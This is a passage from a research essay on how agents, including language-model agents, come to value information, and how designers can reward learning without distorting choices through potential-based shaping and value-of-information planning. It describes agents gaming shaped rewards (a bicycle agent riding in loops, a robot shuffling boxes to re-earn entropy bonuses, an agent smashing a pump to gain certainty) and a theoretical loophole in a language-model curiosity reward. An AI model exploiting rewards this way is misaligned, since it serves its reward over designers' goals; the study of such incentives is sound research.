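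They discuss three objections. The most serious is that a language model learns during a task, because everything it observes enters its context and changes its later predictions. They grant that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that whatever it has learned disappears with the context. They also consider the objection that agents with tools already interact with the world, but answer that interaction is not enough, and cite the planted solutions. The third objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but this ordinarily happens before the agent starts work, too early to help it decide what to look at next.

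The emphasis on fixed weights seems misplaced. The ideal knowledge seeker is as curious as an agent can be, yet like the pump program, it is a fixed function from a history of observations to an action. A language model's context could serve as its belief state in the same way. The planted solutions don't establish whether language-model agents seek information, since an agent may overlook an unexpected file and still learn a great deal from the output it asked for.

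The third condition is therefore the important one, and it is nearly the same as the test for a non-instrumental stake. None of the studies above shows that an ordinary language-model agent meets it, but some specially built systems do. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, revises them as it observes the results of actions, and chooses actions using a curiosity reward. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery runs experiments on real data and receives a reward based on how far each result shifts a language model's belief in a hypothesis. In both systems, the stake in belief comes from a reward that the designers added around the language model.

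### The wiggle room test

One planned experiment comes closer than SAFE to offering an agent a fact that is of no use to the agent itself. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) will have a language model play the moral wiggle room game. In a control version, both payoffs go to the player, so nobody else can be hurt. Separate instructions tell the model to maximise its own payoff, follow norms of fairness, or imagine that observers will judge it, but none of them mentions whether to look.

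Hua predicts that the model will not show wiggle room, because it has no self-image to protect. Under the plan, a result counts as wiggle room only if the model looks at the hidden payoffs less often when another party is involved than in the control version, and also chooses selfishly more often when the payoffs start out hidden than when it sees them all. Requiring both is wise, because a purely selfish player would meet the first condition without avoiding information. It has a reason to look in the control version, where the hidden money is its own, but no reason to look when the other party is involved.

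Under the plan, a difference of 10 percentage points counts as meaningful, and testing may stop after 40 runs in each condition. That is too few to rule out an effect of this size, because the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 11 points if the true rates were near 50%. The game has been in the published literature since 2007, so the model may recognise it and reproduce either what people do or what it has learned they should do.

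The registry entry for Hua's study, last updated on April 30, 2026, lists it as still in development, with an end date of December 31, and gives no results.

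## How can designers reward learning without distorting the agent's choices?

A designer can give an agent a bonus for learning and subtract it later. If the subtraction exactly cancels the bonus, the bonus can guide the agent while it is still working out what to do, without giving it a lasting reason to prefer knowing to not knowing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this for rewards in general, with a method called *potential-based reward shaping*.

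### A bonus that cancels out

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. The added rewards can easily teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because it earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away.

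The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and to pay the agent the discounted new potential minus the old one:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the value estimates did in Gershman's sum, leaving only the first and last terms. The first, $-\Phi(s_0)$, is fixed before the agent acts. The last shrinks to zero if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

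A bonus that cancels out can still help an agent that has not yet learned what its actions lead to. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials to set its initial value estimates. The potentials therefore guide early exploration, and poorly chosen ones can slow learning.

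### Certainty as the potential

In 2013, Eck, Soh and colleagues extended the method to belief states in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. They suggested, among other options, using the agent's certainty as the potential. Measuring certainty with Araya and colleagues' shifted negative entropy, $\Phi(b) = \log_2|S| - H(b)$, gives the pump program a potential of 0.28 at its prior and 1 once it is certain.

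Suppose each bit is worth a point, γ is 0.99, and the plant has no spare pump, so the test is useless. A program that tests the pump receives 0.99 × 1 − 0.28 = 0.71 points. It then loses 0.01 points at every later step, because 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. These losses have a discounted total of 0.99, so the program ends up with −0.28. A program that never tests loses a little under 0.003 points at every step and also ends up with −0.28. The points therefore give a program no reason to sacrifice anything for the useless test. If the spare pump returns, the test will be worth exactly what it adds to the program's decisions. A program also gains nothing by smashing the pump to be certain of its condition.

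This cancellation is arithmetic, so it doesn't require the agent to update by Bayes' rule. It works even if the agent's beliefs drift, provided the new potential at one step is reused as the old potential at the next.

Ordinary information gain has almost the same formula, but without the γ. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that information gain is a potential-based bonus only when γ is 1. When γ is 0.99, a program rewarded for information gain keeps the full 0.72 points if it tests now and gets nothing if it never tests, so it would give up as much as 0.72 points for a test whose result it can't use.

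A task that ends causes a similar problem, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(b_N)$ no longer vanishes and an agent that finishes in a state of certainty keeps its bonus. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Marek Grześ with the solution, which is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends. Without discounting, the program that tests its pump then gains 0.72 points for the test and loses 1 at the end, a net loss of 0.28. The program that doesn't test loses 0.28 at the end, so the totals are again equal.

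Planners that look only a few steps ahead don't reach the point where the bonus is taken back, and Eck and colleagues make use of this. In their test problem, an agent on a grid can check rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. Short-sighted planners tend to leave too early because the exit is a sure 10 points. All three potentials they tried raised the task reward at the shortest planning horizons, and none was significantly worse at longer ones. The most successful was designed for this problem and favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving.

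The guarantee doesn't cover these planners. A planner that counts the 0.71 points for testing the pump but not the later losses will run the useless test. How much harm this does depends on how well the potential guides the planner. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) argues that the best potential would be based on the optimal value function itself, which nobody has in advance. *Information Particle Filter Tree Algorithm for Continuous POMDPs* (2020) suggests negative entropy as a substitute, since both functions are convex in the belief. But negative entropy is also convex in beliefs about facts irrelevant to the task.

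### Paying only for gains

Rewards for learning can repeat the mistake with the bicycle. Suppose a robot is looking for a box on one of eight shelves and has narrowed the search to two equally likely shelves, so its uncertainty about the box's location, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. If it shuffles the boxes, its entropy rises to 3 bits, and a scan brings it back to 1. The robot has learned nothing on balance, but a reward for reducing entropy, with no penalty for increasing it, gives the robot 2 bits of reward each time, so it can keep earning reward by shuffling and scanning forever. A potential-based bonus would subtract 2 bits for the shuffle and add them back for the scan.

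A robot can make a similar mistake without going round in a loop. In *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty about its own position. A fast, risky movement adds $m$ bits and a slow, safe one adds only $h$. After either movement, its sensor provides $k$ bits of information. Lauri and colleagues conclude that information gain favours the fast movement, which they score as $m-k$, over the slow one, which they score as $h-k$. But their own definition measures the fall in entropy from just after the movement to just after the sensor reading, so both movements score $k$.

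Their conclusion does hold if the sensor has more to tell a robot that is more lost, which is often true. For example:

| | Entropy at the start | After moving | After sensing | Information gain | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow movement | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits better |
| Fast movement | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | none |

Information gain favours the fast movement, although moving fast leaves the robot less sure of its position. The general reason, according to Wei, is that expected information gain is concave in the agent's belief before it looks, so an agent with this reward can benefit from being unsure first.

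Lauri and colleagues prefer to penalise the entropy that remains after sensing. With this penalty, the slow movement ranks first, but the agent again has an incentive to smash the pump. Measuring information gain from just after the action removes that incentive but leaves out any uncertainty the action caused. A potential-based bonus avoids both faults because it counts every change in entropy yet gives no net reward for certainty.

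Some rewards for language models also count gains in belief but ignore losses. Auzina and colleagues used such a reward for 20 Questions. At the weight that worked best, a model whose belief in the secret word falls from 4% to 1% and then returns to 4% receives 0.14 points, even though its belief has not risen overall.

Auzina and colleagues ignored losses because, when they counted them in full, large negative values swamped the reward for winning and training went noticeably worse. There is also no sign that their model learned to exploit the loophole, so the risk here is theoretical. The model asked fewer questions as training went on, each extra turn reduced its reward, and it could hardly lower its belief in the secret word on purpose without knowing what the word was. Even if they had counted losses, the guarantee of Ng and colleagues wouldn't have applied. The training method credits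 each question with its own change in belief and the final result, but not with the changes that follow, so a gain on one turn never cancels a loss on another.

### Converting existing curiosity rewards

Most curiosity rewards aren't differences in potential. The reward from random network distillation, for example, depends on everything the agent has seen during training. Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to convert such rewards. The agent receives its curiosity rewards as usual until the last step of an episode, when it receives a penalty equal to their sum, with each reward scaled up to offset discounting. The best policy stays the same if each reward depends only on what the agent has done so far.

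They tested this in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus for rarely visited positions. These are the results for the setting in which the bonus distorted the best policy most often:

| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | never | – |
| Task and curiosity | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
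| The same, with curiosity repaid at the end | never | – |
| The same, with average curiosity subtracted first | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The third version probably failed because a huge penalty at the end of every episode trains the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Subtracting the average brings this penalty's mean close to zero. In the mildest setting, the agent with no curiosity reward finished with the shortest routes, and the one with an ordinary curiosity reward learned fastest.

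Forbes and colleagues observe that subtracting the curiosity bonus later has an advantage, since the agent takes longer to discover that curiosity adds nothing to its total reward. The bonus therefore works best on an agent that doesn't yet understand its own reward.

Late repayment fails in long tasks. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 point that is repaid 1,000 steps later requires a repayment of about 23,000 points. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent never scored. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) had generalised the method so that a designer can choose when the agent repays each bonus. A delay of one step worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, but it still did significantly worse than the unmodified curiosity reward.

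Forbes and colleagues then designed a correction that acts only where curiosity would change which action the agent prefers. Suppose action A is worth 5 task points and 1 curiosity point in the long run, while action B is worth 4 and 3. Without the correction, the agent would prefer B, by 7 points to 6. The method takes just over 1 point off B's curiosity reward, which leaves A slightly ahead. If B were worth only 1.5 curiosity points, A would already be ahead and the method would change nothing. A version that phased in this correction during training scored significantly higher than ordinary curiosity, with 20 runs of each. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single game. The proof also assumes that the agent can estimate the task value of its actions accurately, which is hardest early in training, when the agent most needs curiosity.

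Lidayan and colleagues instead treat everything the agent has experienced as part of its state, so a potential can depend on what the agent knows as well as where it is. For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that agents can't gain from such a bonus at the expense of the task if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. Such a potential eventually levels off, after which the bonus is nearly the same whatever the agent does. The number of different rooms visited meets these conditions, but negative entropy doesn't, because a single observation, such as a ringing alarm, can make the agent less sure. A designer could base the potential on the lowest entropy the agent has reached so far, which would also give the box-shuffling robot no bonus for returning to 1 bit. The theorem covers this variant, but no experiment seems to have tested it. Using a simulated car in a valley, Lidayan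 and colleagues tested a different potential that meets the conditions, and it improved exploration without drawing the agent away from the task.

### Fading, separating and planning

The simplest alternative is to reduce the bonus gradually to zero, so that only the task reward remains by the end of training. But the agent may lose its curiosity while it still needs to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues faded the bonus out over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. A slower schedule might have done better, but it would have left less time for training on the task alone. Designers also can't easily tell in advance when exploration will be complete.

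A designer can also separate exploration from the task. The agent first explores for a fixed time with a reward for learning, then works for the task reward alone, so curiosity can't distort the second phase. But an agent rewarded only for learning may spend the first phase watching a noisy screen, or break the equipment, so it needs a reward that resists noise and a place where it can do no damage. It will also miss facts that don't exist yet, such as which of two doors will be open tomorrow. These problems follow from the design, and the pages of results on curiosity contain no clean comparison between separate phases and a mixed reward.

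In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise language-model agents for any step that produces an observation they have already seen in that episode, rather than rewarding novelty. This reduced repeated and invalid actions in simulated household tasks and online shopping, and raised success rates. A screen full of static would avoid the penalty but bring no bonus, so it should tempt these agents less than it tempts an agent rewarded for surprise. However, the penalty also applies to useful checks. An agent that reads a pressure gauge twice and finds it unchanged has learned that the pressure is steady, but is penalised for the second reading.

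The most direct solution is to drop the bonus and have the agent estimate what a fact is worth to the task. An ideal planner in a POMDP already does this. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published an approximate version for language models in September. Their assistant, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a user what an ambiguous request means:

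1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each possible question, the assistant simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be.
3. It asks the best question only if its expected result, after subtracting the cost of asking and answering, is better than that of acting now.

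REVOIR was compared with a version that chose questions by information gain and another that asked until its entropy was low enough. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, these two gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction would supply the same information. In tests with a smaller model, every other method asked more questions than REVOIR.

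The second test was a set of simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went along. So separating asking from acting can work, at least if the agent uses the value of information to decide when to stop asking.

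REVOIR's main weakness is that it looks only one question ahead. Suppose an ordinary meal scores 5 points, while a special one scores 10 if both guests like it and 0 otherwise, and each guest has a 50% chance of liking it. Asking about one guest doesn't raise the expected score, because even after a "yes" the special meal's expected score is only 5, the same as the ordinary meal's. Asking about both raises the expected score from 5 to 6.25, but an assistant that values one question at a time will ask neither. REVOIR's estimates also depend on a language model's judgement of what users want, and the users in both tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did find that REVOIR performed fairly well with an inaccurate model of the user.

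Planning like this seems the best choice for systems that can do it, because it never gives the agent a reason to care about its own beliefs that the designer then has to cancel. An agent that is still learning what its actions do can't make such estimates, so it may need a curiosity reward. The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge favours correcting that reward where it conflicts with the task, rather than fading it out or collecting it all at the end.

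### Which facts should the agent receive?

Sometimes a designer can't stop an agent from caring about its own beliefs, perhaps because this came from training rather than from an explicitly written reward. The designer can still control which facts reach the agent.

If the objective penalises bad news or certainty, designers should give the agent the facts it needs for a decision automatically. The pump program that loses 5 points for being certain refuses the test if it can. If the plant sends it the result anyway, it loses the 5 points whatever it does next, so it chooses correctly between running and replacing the pump, and its expected task reward rises from 4 points to 8.4.

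A default that the agent can switch off may not be enough, since a program may not be as reluctant to opt out as Grossman's players were. The agent should therefore receive the fact before it decides, with no option to refuse, and someone else should decide which facts are necessary. The designer also has to stop the agent from undoing what it has learned. For example, the pump program would give up almost 5 points to swap the tested pump for an untested one before the penalty was applied.

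An agent that is rewarded for learning has the opposite problem, and needs a penalty or a limit on learning things it doesn't need. If the agent in the maze of posters earns 0.1 points per bit, reading a 10-bit serial number is worth 1 point to it. Deducting 1 point for each poster it reads cancels this, and the agent will then read only posters that help with the task. If the designer can change the reward, leaving the posters out of it is simpler. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) does something similar for robots, with a reward based on task-relevant uncertainty instead of all uncertainty.

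Prices can also deter an agent from seeking useful facts, as they did for most models in SAFE, so necessary facts should stay free. Limiting the number of posters an agent can read caps the time it can waste, and designers don't have to estimate what a bit is worth to the agent. But if useful and useless facts count toward the same limit, the agent may use it up on whatever contains the most bits.

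Both rules are derived from how such agents choose. SAFE tested how prices affect language models, and Grossman tested how defaults affect people, but neither studied an artificial agent known to care about its own beliefs. A designer who doesn't know whether an agent seeks or avoids information can apply both rules at once, by delivering the information the decision requires and charging for the rest. An agent that avoids information would then still get what it needs, and an agent that seeks it would have less reason to collect useless facts.
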